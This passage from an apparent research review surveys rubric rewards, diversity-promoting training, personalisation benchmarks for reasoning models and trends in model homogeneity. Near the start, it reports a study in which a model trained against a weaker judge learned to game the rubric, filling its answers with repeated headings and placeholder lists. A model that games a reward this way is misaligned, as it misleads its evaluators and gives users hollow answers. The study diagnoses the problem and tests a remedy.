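Most open-ended requests can't be turned into a game, so developers often use rubrics. A language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

(total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

For Priya's birthday, a rubric might weight avoiding surprises at 3, including birds at 2 and staying within budget at 1. An owl walk that she knows about in advance but that goes over budget would score 5/6. Any idea that met all three criteria would score 6/6, so an ideal rubric allows many different answers.

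Real rubrics also include general criteria, such as "well-organized", that a model can learn to satisfy in the same way every time. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with a weaker judge and tested it every 20 steps with a stronger one. On HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult medical requests, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and declined afterward, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72%. In a second experiment with science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

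Their remedy removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick earns a reward every time. Later in training, this raised the score given by the stronger judge by up to 7 points on science and 3 on medicine. It also kept token-level entropy higher, but the researchers did not compare the content of repeated answers. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) describes a related problem, in which the total rubric score rises while the scores on its dimensions diverge.

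Rubric training can also miss good answers that the model rarely tries. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RISE-RL*, add to a model's prompt the criteria it most often fails. They keep the resulting answers that score above the model's usual average and train it to produce them without the added criteria. With thinking off, ordinary rubric training left Qwen3-14B's creative writing score at about 65, where it had started, while the new method raised it to 71. The researchers also measured diversity, which was 5.8% higher with their method.

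### Rewarding quality and variety together

Training can also reward variety directly. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) introduced DARLING, which groups a model's answers by meaning and multiplies each answer's quality by the share of the other answers that differ from it. Suppose a model suggests five picnics of quality 0.9, two owl walks of quality 0.8 and one pottery class of quality 0.5. Three of the seven other answers differ from a given picnic, so each picnic gets a reward of 0.9 × 3/7 = 0.39. The pottery class differs from all seven, so it gets the full 0.5. An owl walk is nearly as good as a picnic but rarer, and it gets the highest reward, 0.8 × 6/7 = 0.69. In tests on models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, DARLING produced better and more varied answers than GRPO.

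*Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) retested DARLING on Qwen3-8B with thinking on. It compared DARLING with Diversified GRPO, which measures variety by embedding distance, and with the paper's own method, creative priming. This method leaves the answering model unchanged and trains a second model to write a short piece of advice, or primer, for each request. For a story about time travel, one primer was to focus on a single object that shouldn't exist in that era. Training rewards the second model when its primers lead to good and varied answers.

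The table gives results for 64 answers to each of 100 prompts. In the last three rows, the reward also favoured novelty, meaning distance from the original model's answers. The last column counts only distinct answers that were both good and novel.

| Training | Quality | Embedding distance × 100 | Distinct answers | Good, novel and distinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5 | 12.3 | 18.1 | none by definition |
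| Diversified GRPO | 87.5 | 26.0 | 37.1 | 6.0 |
| DARLING | 93.6 | 11.7 | 20.5 | 1.8 |
| Creative priming | 88.2 | 31.2 | 39.5 | 16.1 |
| Diversified GRPO, novelty | 77.3 | 34.0 | 33.4 | 7.6 |
| DARLING, novelty | 88.4 | 18.0 | 28.1 | 16.4 |
| Creative priming, novelty | 85.7 | 33.4 | 45.3 | 22.8 |

DARLING raised quality here but barely changed variety. The earlier result compared DARLING with GRPO, which may itself reduce variety, so the two findings are consistent. The other methods roughly doubled the number of distinct answers but lowered quality by two or three points, and pushing for novelty usually lowered it further. So a model that thinks before answering can give much more varied answers if its training rewards them, though quality often falls.

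Creative priming had an advantage in this comparison because each of its 64 answers came from a different primer, while the other models were given the same prompt every time. Even an untrained model's primers raised the embedding distance from 12.3 to 20.6, with no loss of quality. Training the primer model raised the distance to 31.2. Four commercial models that were not used in the training gave 4.5 to 10 times as many distinct answers with the trained model's primers as without them.

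## Comparisons on personalised tasks

In a personalised task, a model must tailor its answer to one user, usually with some of that user's earlier writing or choices in the prompt. Luo and colleagues found that reasoning models often did worse at such tasks than ordinary models of the same size, and attributed this to training that favours convergent thinking. The result depends on the model's size and on how much of the user's history is in the prompt, and several simpler explanations fit it at least as well as theirs.

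### The LaMP comparison

Luo and colleagues used seven tasks from LaMP, a benchmark based mostly on records of what real people wrote or chose. In four, the model picks from a fixed list: which of two papers a researcher would cite, which of 15 categories suits a news article, which of 15 tags a user would give a film, and how many stars a customer gave a product. In the other three, it uses the user's style to write a news headline, a title for a scholarly paper or a paraphrase of a tweet.

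The comparison covered 200 users. Each prompt contained zero, one or four examples from the user's history, chosen by keyword search for their similarity to the question. The ordinary model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the reasoning model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model of the same size distilled from R1.

| Task (measure) | Ordinary, 1 example | Reasoning, 1 example | Ordinary, 4 examples | Reasoning, 4 examples |
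|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation (accuracy) | 0.675 | 0.650 | 0.760 | 0.712 |
| News category (accuracy) | 0.640 | 0.698 | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Film tag (accuracy) | 0.320 | 0.332 | 0.455 | 0.403 |
| Product rating (average error, lower is better) | 0.360 | 0.383 | 0.280 | 0.325 |
| News headline (ROUGE-1) | 0.125 | 0.152 | 0.179 | 0.166 |
| Scholarly title (ROUGE-1) | 0.148 | 0.406 | 0.304 | 0.413 |
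| Tweet paraphrase (ROUGE-1) | 0.370 | 0.338 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

ROUGE-1 measures how many words an answer shares with the stored answer. With four examples, the ordinary model led on five tasks, tied on tweets and lost clearly on titles. With one example, the reasoning model led on four of the seven tasks. Some gaps are small. The citation scores of 0.760 and 0.712, for example, differ by about ten users.

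The large gap on titles probably comes from length. With four examples, the ordinary model wrote an average of 94 tokens when asked for a title. Real titles in LaMP average 9.7 tokens, according to *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (2026). ROUGE usually combines recall with precision, so extra words lower the score. If a real title has ten words, a 94-word answer that includes eight of them scores about 0.15, while a ten-word answer that includes four scores 0.40.

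A second study, *PRIME* (Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang, 2025), supports this reading. It tested the same two models on LaMP titles with a different sample of users. The reasoning model scored 0.407, close to the 0.381 that Luo and colleagues measured with no user history. But the ordinary model scored 0.448 with no history, compared with 0.114 in Luo and colleagues' test, and so outscored the reasoning model.

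Adding four examples from the user's history also improved the ordinary model more than the reasoning model on six of the seven tasks. On news categorisation, for instance, the ordinary model's accuracy rose from 0.615 to 0.795, while the reasoning model's rose from 0.605 to 0.697. Luo and colleagues conclude that reasoning models make poor use of retrieved examples. On headlines and titles, though, the ordinary model may have gained more simply because the examples led it to write at the right length, since its average headline shrank from 100 tokens to 23.

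The ordinary model's advantage disappeared in larger models. Luo and colleagues repeated the test with four sizes of Qwen2.5 and their distilled counterparts. With four examples, the ordinary model led on six of seven tasks at both 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, but the reasoning model led on five of seven at both 14 and 32 billion. Length may again explain part of this. The two larger ordinary models wrote titles of about 41 tokens, twice as long as the smaller models' titles, which lowered their scores. But length can't explain the larger reasoning models' lead on product ratings, because a rating is one digit. At 32 billion parameters, the average error was 0.200 for the reasoning model and 0.245 for the ordinary one.

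### Too little divergent thinking, or too much

Luo and colleagues describe divergent thinking as exploring several intermediate hypotheses and incorporating details specific to the user. They first argue that reasoning models do too little of it, but then propose a reasoning template that "curbs divergent thinking" and suggest that exploratory reasoning makes a model overlook the user's profile. In the revised paper, they instead argue that the models do explore, but that their exploration is not directed at the user.

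The statements conflict only if "divergent" means the same thing each time.

| Claim | Property it concerns | What Luo and colleagues measured |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models lack divergent thinking | Search within a trace, for hypotheses about the user | 97.4% of traces never mention the user's profile or intent |
| The template curbs divergent thinking | Search within a trace, in the form of false starts | Backtracking markers fell from 15.9 to 11.0 per 1,000 words |
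| Exploration makes answers inconsistent | Sample diversity | Two runs of the reasoning model almost never produced the same headline, title or tweet |

The first two claims are compatible, since a model could consider too few ideas about the user and still waste words on false starts. But the measurements support them only weakly. The backtracking markers include "wait", "alternatively", "maybe", "however" and "but". A "but" may only join two halves of a sentence, and an "alternatively" may introduce the kind of new hypothesis that the model supposedly lacks. The ordinary model wrote no chain of thought, so its rate of backtracking markers can't serve as a baseline.

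A model can use a person's history without mentioning the person, so the figure of 97.4% doesn't by itself show that the reasoning model ignored the history. The model answered 46.5% of citation questions correctly with no examples, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, and 71.2% with four examples. It must have drawn on the examples to improve that much, perhaps by comparing the candidate papers with the earlier ones without describing those as a profile.

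The reasoning model repeated a title exactly in 0.0% of pairs of runs, compared with 20.7% for the ordinary model. If RLVR had reduced the reasoning model's sample diversity, its answers would be expected to repeat more often. The comparison can't show whether it did, because the models ran at different temperatures (0.6 and 0). None of the three claims concerns originality, and LaMP would penalise it because the best score goes to the words the user wrote.

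### Simpler explanations for the gap

The reasoning model often ignored the required format. With four examples, it gave something other than a bare label, such as "The category for this article is sports", on 33.8% of the multiple-choice questions, compared with 1.3% for the ordinary model. These violations cause trouble when another program has to read the answers, but they explain less of the accuracy gap than you might expect from how often they occur. On citations, 51% of the reasoning model's answers broke the format, yet 71.2% were scored as correct, so the scoring must have accepted many badly formatted answers. On film tags, the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen broke the format only 0.5% of the time and was still 11 points less accurate than ordinary Qwen.

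Temperature is a stronger candidate. Luo and colleagues ran each test three times and counted how often two runs agreed. On citations, the reasoning model's answers differed in 25.3% of pairs and the ordinary model's in 12.0%. There are only two options, so whenever two valid answers differ, exactly one of them is wrong. The rest of a model's errors are questions it got wrong both times:

wrong both times = error rate − (disagreement rate / 2)

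This gives 28.8 − 12.7 = 16.1% for the reasoning model and 24.0 − 6.0 = 18.0% for the ordinary model. The reasoning model was wrong in both runs slightly less often, so its whole deficit on this task comes from answers that changed between runs. A temperature of 0.6 makes such changes more likely. Taking the majority answer from several runs might have closed the gap.

The models' training also differed in more than reasoning. The reasoning model came from distillation, which caused the largest loss of variety in Olmo 3 Think, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of RLVR. DeepSeek also started from Llama's base model, so the reasoning model lacks the instruction and preference tuning that Meta gave the ordinary version, which could account for the format errors. For its distilled Qwen models, DeepSeek started from mathematics versions of Qwen2.5 at the two smaller sizes and general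 versions at the two larger ones, so the improvement with size may come partly from a better starting point.

### R2P: a fixed plan for the model's reasoning

The remedy that Luo and colleagues propose is called Reinforced Reasoning for Personalization (R2P). Despite the name, it involves no training:

1. The prompt contains a template with steps for the model to follow. It should analyse the question, infer the user's preferences, draw on the retrieved examples, draft an answer, check the format and remove anything unnecessary.
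2. When the model finishes its reasoning, a program checks it against a list of those steps. If the model has skipped the user, the program adds a sentence such as "Wait, let me analyze the user profile", and the model continues from there.
3. The model produces two candidate answers this way. It then sees both in a new prompt and writes a final answer.

With four examples from the user's history, R2P improved the distilled Llama model on all six tasks tested:

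| Task | Reasoning model | With R2P | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | 0.712 | 0.743 | 0.760 |
| News category | 0.697 | 0.720 | 0.795 |
| Film tag | 0.403 | 0.427 | 0.455 |
| Product rating (error) | 0.325 | 0.257 | 0.280 |
| News headline | 0.166 | 0.174 | 0.179 |
| Scholarly title | 0.413 | 0.429 | 0.304 |

The ordinary model, which had no template and only one attempt, still led on four of the six. With one example instead of four, R2P helped on citations and ratings but lowered accuracy on film tags from 0.332 to 0.282.

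Luo and colleagues tested other models with only the template and the checklist. The distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen improved slightly on most tasks. The 7-billion-parameter version improved on citations, from 0.675 to 0.747, but got worse at news categories and product ratings. The gain on citations may be smaller than this, because Luo and colleagues say the 0.675 comes from their earlier comparison, where the same model scored 0.723.

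R2P roughly halved the rate of format errors, from 33.8% to 17.1%. It was less successful at getting the model to consider the user. In a controlled rerun, 79.3% of traces still never mentioned the user, down from 95.9%. The gains may therefore come as much from better-formatted answers and re-examining two candidates as from better reasoning about the user. Adding a third candidate slightly reduced performance in most cases. These results don't suggest that the model needed to explore more freely, since a fixed plan leaves it less freedom than before.

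### Results on other benchmarks

*PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu et al., 2025) tests whether models can judge which answer suits a user without having to work out what that user is like. It gave each model a written description of a person, a question and two possible answers, and asked which answer suited the person better. Human raters had chosen the right answer in each of the 8,298 cases. Seven reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek scored between 79.0% and 79.9%. Ten chat models scored between 76.0% and 80.0%, with GPT-4.1 at the top.

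Tao and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not bring better personalisation. On this benchmark, reasoning models scored about the same as related ordinary models, or perhaps slightly higher. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.4% and DeepSeek-V3 78.9%, while the thinking version of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 79.0% and the ordinary version 77.7%. At 32 billion parameters, the distilled Qwen scored 77.7% and the ordinary one 77.6%. These results show no harm from reasoning, but they have limited bearing on open-ended work because the models chose between finished answers instead of writing their own.

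The main test in *PRIME* comes from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and give an award to any reply that changes their mind. The model sees a post and ten replies and has to rank them by how likely each is to have persuaded that author. The test set has 133 posts by 41 authors, with 7,514 earlier conversations as history. The scores below average four measures of ranking, and the models saw no user history:

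| | Ordinary | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 26.6 | 25.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 27.9 | 23.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 30.2 | 31.2 |

Zhang and colleagues had removed posts that the two smaller ordinary models could answer easily. This should have put those models at a disadvantage, yet they beat their distilled counterparts. As in LaMP, the reasoning model did better at 14 billion parameters. But since neither kind of model was given any information about the author, the table doesn't show how well they use a person's history.

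Zhang and colleagues then tested whether thinking helps when it is about the user. For each author, they trained a small set of additional weights on that author's history. They gave a model the author's past questions, the answers and a summary of the author, and had it write reasoning that connected them. They kept the reasoning that led to the right answer and trained the personalised model to produce similar reasoning. This raised the ranking score by 0.9 to 4.1 points over the personalised model alone in five of six models, and lowered it by 0.3 in the smallest.

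Extra training could explain some of that gain, but models without it also did better when they were given a few of the author's past conversations and prompted to reason about the author. Every measure improved except how often the first choice was right. In one example, the model picked a reply that exposed flawed data, and its reasoning cited the author's concern for sound methods. A distilled reasoning model identified the same flaw but preferred replies with broader counter-evidence.

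On LaMP, reasoning about the user improved results for citations, film tags and headlines, but results for ratings and titles were worse than with the personalised weights alone.

Lai, Yang and colleagues (October 2026) report the cleanest test of thinking itself in an appendix to *MIRROR*. They ran two Qwen3 models with thinking off and on, using tasks from LongLaMP, a benchmark similar to LaMP but with longer texts. The models wrote abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts. All three measures, ROUGE-1, METEOR and BERTScore, compare the model's text with what the user wrote. METEOR counts matching words more flexibly than ROUGE-1, and BERTScore compares meanings through embeddings.

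| Model | ROUGE-1, off → on | METEOR, off → on | BERTScore, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.266 → 0.291 | 0.144 → 0.162 | 0.838 → 0.835 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.333 → 0.322 | 0.199 → 0.185 | 0.847 → 0.834 |

Thinking raised two of the three scores for the smaller model and lowered all three for the larger one. Lai and colleagues conclude that reasoning and personalisation are related but distinct abilities. The test seems to have used the base versions of the models, which receive no user history elsewhere in the paper. If so, it measures whether thinking helps a model guess what a typical author would write, which is not quite personalisation.

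### Training on rewards for fitting one user

Developers can also reward a model's reasoning for suiting a particular person. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset of 1,000 invented users who reveal their preferences only indirectly. For example, a user might ask for help with an email that mentions a favourite food. At the end of a long conversation history, the user asks a question. In the multiple-choice version, all four options are reasonable, but only one suits that user. In the open-ended version, the model writes a reply, and a judge model decides whether it reflects the hidden preference.

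One study trained Qwen3-4B using GRPO with thinking turned on, after a short period of supervised fine-tuning. The model scored 53.8% on multiple-choice questions and 56.0% on open-ended ones, compared with 45.6% and 46.2% for GPT-5-Chat. It also did better than a version trained with supervised fine-tuning alone. GRPO can therefore improve personalisation when the reward concerns the user, although the study did not train a version with the same rewards but without thinking.

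The main model trained on a mix of 80% multiple-choice and 20% open-ended questions. The same amount of training on multiple-choice questions alone left open-ended performance 13.1% lower. This resembles the central worry about RLVR, because the model learned to recognise the right answer for a user but became less able to write one. Training only on open-ended questions lowered multiple-choice performance by 18.2% and even open-ended performance by 3.7%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the judge's scores were too unstable to train on alone.

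*PersonaMem-v2* also reports that reasoning ability drives success on its benchmark, citing the top scores of reasoning models such as o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. *PersonaFeedback* found almost no advantage for reasoning models. The most likely reason for the difference is that *PersonaFeedback* gives the model a description of the user, while *PersonaMem-v2* requires the model to infer one from scattered clues. Reasoning may help more with inferring a profile than with using one.

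In 2026, several groups extended this kind of training. *Learning to Reason for Multi-Step Retrieval of Personal Context* (2026) uses GRPO to teach a model to search a user's history several times while it reasons, instead of receiving a few examples at the start. This addresses the weakness that Luo and colleagues described in retrieved examples. *Training LLMs with Reinforcement Learning for Intent-Aware Personalized Question Answering* (2026) has the model write down a guess at what the user wants before it answers. A judge scores the answer against criteria specific to that user, and the reward includes a penalty for length. The guess is not rewarded directly, so the training needs no record of what users actually intended.

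*From Correctness to Preference* (2026) applies the idea to agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. It replaces a correctness-only reward with one that also draws on a learned model of the user's preferences. One difficulty is that past choices are an imperfect guide to a person's taste, since someone may have bought a popular book because everyone else did.

### One hidden answer or many good ones

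Most of these tests meet the definition of a convergent task. A LaMP question has one stored answer, such as the three-star rating a customer gave. Predicting that rating is hard because the model lacks information about the customer, not because many ratings would be acceptable. Broad search can still help, as it does with a difficult equation, but offering five different ratings does not. The Change My View and multiple-choice tests work the same way.

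Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PrefDisco*, treat personalisation explicitly as the discovery of something hidden. Each simulated user has a profile of preferences for a given question, such as plain language or reassurance, and the model may ask up to five questions before it answers. The score for an answer is

alignment = Σ (weight of the preference × how well the answer satisfies it)

where the weights add up to 1. Many different texts could score well, but they all have to fit the same profile. Across 21 models, attempts at personalisation suited the user *worse* than a generic answer in 29.0% of cases. On average, the models asked only 1.42 questions, so they often answered before they knew what the user wanted.

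Lai and colleagues note that a personalised request can have several valid answers, although their main measures compare each answer with a single text. An owl walk, a boat trip to a seabird colony and a weekend in a bird hide would all suit Priya. Knowing the user narrows the set of good answers but still leaves several, so personalised idea generation is still a divergent task. LaMP's rating and citation tasks are poor evidence about it.

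Personalisation also requires answers that vary with the user. As in the tests of idea generation, total entropy splits into two parts, which here are the variety a single user would see and the variety that depends on who is asking. Suppose four people each want a different birthday idea. One model always gives each person the right idea. Another picks one of the four at random, whoever asks, and so satisfies one person in four on average. Both have a total entropy of 2 bits, but all of it depends on the user in the first model and none of it does in the second. A training stage could remove the random variety and leave the model better at personalisation, even though its sample diversity for each user had fallen to zero.

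Narrowing would do harm if it pulled every user towards the typical answer. Jiang and colleagues saw this kind of pattern in commercial models. The models were right 48.9% of the time when a user's preference matched the stereotype for their background, and 33.0% when it contradicted the stereotype. The test can't show whether RLVR, an earlier training stage or the original training text caused this.

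Sample diversity can also be useful when there is a single hidden answer, because it gives a selection program more to choose from. Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, had Qwen3-4B write up to 30 candidates for each LaMP or LongLaMP request and then picked one. They derive an approximate rule for the quality of the chosen candidate:

quality(N) ≈ μ + ρ × σ × c × √(ln N)

Here N is the number of candidates, μ is their average quality, σ is how much their quality varies, and c is a constant. The correlation ρ measures how well the selection program's scores track the user's real preferences, and it equals 1 for a perfect selector. The square-root term grows slowly with N, so going from 5 candidates to 30 increases the gain by only 45%. If training halved σ, it would halve the gain at any number of candidates.

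With a perfect selector, which picks the candidate closest to what the user wrote, 5 to 10 candidates were enough to beat a model fine-tuned for that user. Real selectors did much worse. One trained on all users together was no better than chance at choosing scholarly titles, and for 46% of requests it tended to score worse candidates higher. Zhang and He improved on this with a selector for each user that learns to give less weight to unreliable training examples. With 30 candidates, it closed between 51% and 84% of the gap to perfect selection, depending on the task.

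The candidates came from an ordinary instruction-tuned model sampled at high temperatures (1.5 and 1.7). Measuring μ and σ in the same model before and after RLVR would show whether a better average answer makes up for less variety among the candidates.

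## Observations of released models from 2023 to 2026

Companies rarely publish the training recipes or earlier checkpoints of their released models, but researchers can still compare what the models write. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found that individual models give similar answers to open-ended requests, and that answers from different companies' models often resemble each other too.

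### Repetition within a model and agreement between models

Jiang and colleagues built their dataset, Infinity-Chat, by selecting 26,070 real requests with many acceptable answers from a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 58% ask for creative writing or other creative content, and 15% ask for ideas. They gave 100 of these requests to more than 70 models and sampled 50 answers from each model at a temperature of 1.0.

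The study separates *repetition within a model* from *agreement between models*. Repetition means that one model gives similar answers when sampled repeatedly on the same request. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity between a model's answers was above 0.8, where similarity is one minus embedding distance. Agreement means that different models give similar answers. Average similarity between pairs of models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto, word for word, for a self-help page.

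Repetition within a model and similarity between models can each occur without the other. If one model always suggests a picnic for Priya's birthday and another always suggests an owl walk, each is completely repetitive, but their answers never match. If both suggest a picnic half the time and an owl walk half the time, neither is very repetitive, but a user who switches from one to the other gets no new ideas.

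A similarity of 0.8 is less striking than it sounds. Jiang and colleagues gave only one reference point, a similarity of about 0.1 between answers to unrelated requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used the same models' answers to compare pairs that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, so the lowest averages between models are no higher than the similarity expected between two different ideas. There is still some real repetition, because 61% of the same-request pairs in the original study scored above 0.8, compared with 20% to 32% of the different-idea pairs.

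The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. The paper first described the answers as two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver", and a later version calls them two prominent regions of a plot. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the metaphors from 43 of the original models, 90% used a river and only 3% used weaving, so the answers were more concentrated than two equal clusters would be, with a long tail of rare alternatives. But time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tested on newer models.

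People may mention rivers just as often, but neither study compared the models with people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, so they didn't use them.

They also found that asking the model to write as a poet known for startling images reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the answers the labelling model could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

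### Three years of releases

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, looked for a trend over time in agreement between models. They tested 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model answered the 100 Infinity-Chat requests and took the Alternate Uses Task, which is derived from Guilford's brick test and asks for unusual uses of ten everyday objects. Patel and colleagues grouped the models into nine successive release periods and measured the embedding distance between answers from different providers within each period.

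On the Alternate Uses Task, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the first period to below 0.40 in the last. On Infinity-Chat, it fell less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The analysis was repeated 1,000 times with different models representing each provider, to check that no single provider's models were responsible, and the trend was downward every time.

The test may explain part of the larger fall. The Alternate Uses Task is famous, and newer models may have seen more of the same published answers during training. Patel and colleagues also embedded each list of uses as a single text, so changes in the lists' length or layout could affect the distance. They leave checks on length for later work.

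A fall in this distance doesn't have to mean that models from different providers have become harder to tell apart. Each model gave only one answer per prompt, so the distance includes the random variation in each model's own answers. For cosine distance, the two parts add up exactly:

distance between models = average distance within the models + ½ × |m₁ − m₂|²

where m₁ and m₂ are the average embeddings of each model's answers, after scaling every embedding to length 1. Suppose the distance within each of two models falls from 0.20 to 0.12, while the last term rises from 0.10 to 0.13. The distance between the models falls from 0.30 to 0.25 even though their typical answers have moved apart. The decline that Patel and colleagues found could therefore come from more agreement between models, more repetition within each model, or both.

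Qiu, Hu and colleagues measured repetition and agreement separately in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026). They took one open model from each of five families for each year from 2024 to 2026, and collected at least 30 usable answers per model to each of 279 Infinity-Chat requests. They compared the answers on 25 measures of content, wording, grammar, layout and style.

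The distance within models changed significantly on 22 measures and fell on 17 of them, so newer models repeated themselves more. The distance between models changed significantly on 21 measures and rose on 14. These counts are only a rough summary because many of the measures overlap (two of them concern lists, for example). The individual results are more informative:

| What the measure compares | Change in distance between models, 2024 to 2026 |
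|---|---|
| Meaning of the whole answer (embedding) | −10.0% |
| Content, sentence by sentence | +9.6% |
| Shared sequences of words | +3.2% |
| Whether the answer uses lists | −39.8% |
| Length | +31.5% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +78.0% |
| Closing phrases | +169.0% |

The first row agrees with Patel and colleagues, who also found that embedding distance between models fell. The disagreement is over whether that fall means the models' ideas are converging. The second row is the most important evidence against convergence, because a user looking for ideas gains little from models that end their answers in different ways. Answers of different lengths may also match less well sentence by sentence, so the growing differences in length could account for some of the 9.6% rise.

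### How well embedding distance tracks meaning

Qiu and colleagues had three people rate each of 90 pairs of answers for similarity of meaning and of form, to find out which measures match human judgement. The correlation with ratings of meaning was 0.417 for embeddings of whole answers and 0.606 when the same embedding model compared the answers sentence by sentence. The correlation between whole-answer embeddings and ratings of form was 0.140, which was not statistically significant.

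A single embedding mostly captures an answer's topic, and answers to the same request usually share a topic. If one model sends Priya to hear owls at dusk and another puts her on a boat to a seabird colony, both answers concern a birthday, the coast and birds, though their sentences have much less in common. In one real pair of answers from the study, the embeddings had a similarity of 0.85, but people rated the answers' overall similarity 2 out of 5.

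This weakness affects much of the evidence on open-ended work, including the comparisons of Olmo 3 checkpoints and several of the tests with thinking on and off. Those results still have some value, because a correlation of 0.417 is informative and averages over many answers are more reliable than single pairs. But small changes in embedding distance, such as the fall from 0.34 to 0.32 on Infinity-Chat, are weak evidence that users see fewer ideas.

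### Why release dates can't isolate RLVR

Between 2023 and 2026, developers adopted RLVR, but they also changed their training text, made models larger, distilled more of them from other models and revised their preference tuning. Several of these changes could make models more alike. Newer models may have learned from web pages that older models wrote. If two companies distil from the same teacher, their models may both learn to give that teacher's most frequent answers. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data and contamination with model-written text as possible causes, but leave the question open.

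The timing of the decline doesn't establish whether RLVR caused it. Patel and colleagues fitted a straight line to a series that begins before RLVR came into general use, and a straight line can't show whether a new kind of training changed the trend. The decline on Infinity-Chat is clearest from 2025 onward, when reasoning models were spreading, but distillation and model-written training data were spreading then too. The mix of providers also changed over the three years as new companies entered the market.

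Narrowing during RLVR could either raise or lower agreement between models. Under the simple theory, each model tends to settle on whichever acceptable answer it already gives most often. Suppose one model suggests a picnic 60% of the time and another does so 55% of the time, and both otherwise suggest an owl walk. They agree 51% of the time. If both narrow completely to their most common answers, they always agree. But if the second model had started at 45%, the same narrowing would reduce agreement from 49% to zero. Repetition within each model rises in both cases, so it is a better sign of narrowing than agreement between models, though any training stage could have caused the repetition.

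Qiu and colleagues also compared two open training pipelines, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage. The embedding distance between the two models fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after RLVR, so about nine-tenths of the convergence after SFT came from preference tuning. Karouzos and colleagues had likewise found that most of Olmo 3's loss of variety came before reinforcement learning. Qiu's comparison covers only one pair of pipelines, both built by the Allen Institute for AI, so models from companies with less similar recipes might not converge in the same way.

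Reward models, which some developers use in preference tuning, might add to the convergence. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that reward models matched the average ratings less well among answers that people considered about equally good. Some of this drop in correlation is a statistical effect, because correlations usually shrink when researchers keep only items with similar scores, even if the reward model is no worse at judging them. GX-Chen and colleagues showed that if a reward model scores two equally good answers differently, training can magnify the gap.

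Qiu and colleagues switched thinking off in models that can run with or without it, to make the comparison fairer. Their results for 2026 therefore describe how recent models answer without a chain of thought, which may not be how people use them.

### Creativity benchmarks

If training for verifiable answers improves divergent thinking less than it improves mathematics and code, the strongest models should have a smaller lead on divergent tasks. *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports roughly this pattern. It scored 17 models from 0 to 1 on eight tasks in three areas. The first two rows below give separate averages for ten open models with fewer than 80 billion parameters and seven much larger "frontier-scale" models. The last two rows show two of those seven.

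| | Divergent thinking | Creative writing | Logical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller open models | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Frontier-scale models | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (ordinary) | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Hou and colleagues conclude that the frontier-scale models have no significant advantage over the smaller models in divergent thinking, and suggest that developers have put no special emphasis on it. The frontier-scale models did score slightly higher on average, but the smaller models already scored high, which left less room for a lead. RLVR is unlikely to explain the pattern, because R1 is the only one of the seven models that its developer marketed as a reasoning model.

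R1 and V3 make a useful comparison because DeepSeek built both from the same base model. V3 led in all three areas, but R1 scored slightly higher on a combined measure of diversity (0.742 against 0.728), so it doesn't appear to have lost variety in exchange for correct answers. However, R1's low score on logical reasoning, the area its training should have helped most, suggests a problem with the test conditions. Hou and colleagues cut answers off at 4,096 tokens on most tasks and 2,000 on the mathematics task, and R1 may have used much of that limit for its chain of thought.

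The divergent tasks in *CreativityPrism* include the Alternate Uses Task and the test in which a model lists ten unrelated words. Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026) argue that such tests are too easy for current models, which have often seen them in training. In their benchmark, CREATE, a model instead has to find as many strong and different connections as possible between two real people or things. In one question, it has to connect the racing driver Sebastian Vettel to a partner of Kelly Piquet. One answer is that Vettel and Max Verstappen, Piquet's partner, both drove for the Toro Rosso team.

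A model's score is the sum, over all the connections it lists, of

γ^(i−1) × quality × distance from the most similar earlier connection

where i is the connection's place in the list and γ, which is at most 1, represents the user's patience. Quality is 0 if any link is false. Otherwise it runs from 1 to 5 and depends on the vaguest link, so "both are European" would earn little. With γ at 0.9, two completely different connections of quality 4 score 4 + 3.6 = 7.6, and two identical ones score 4.

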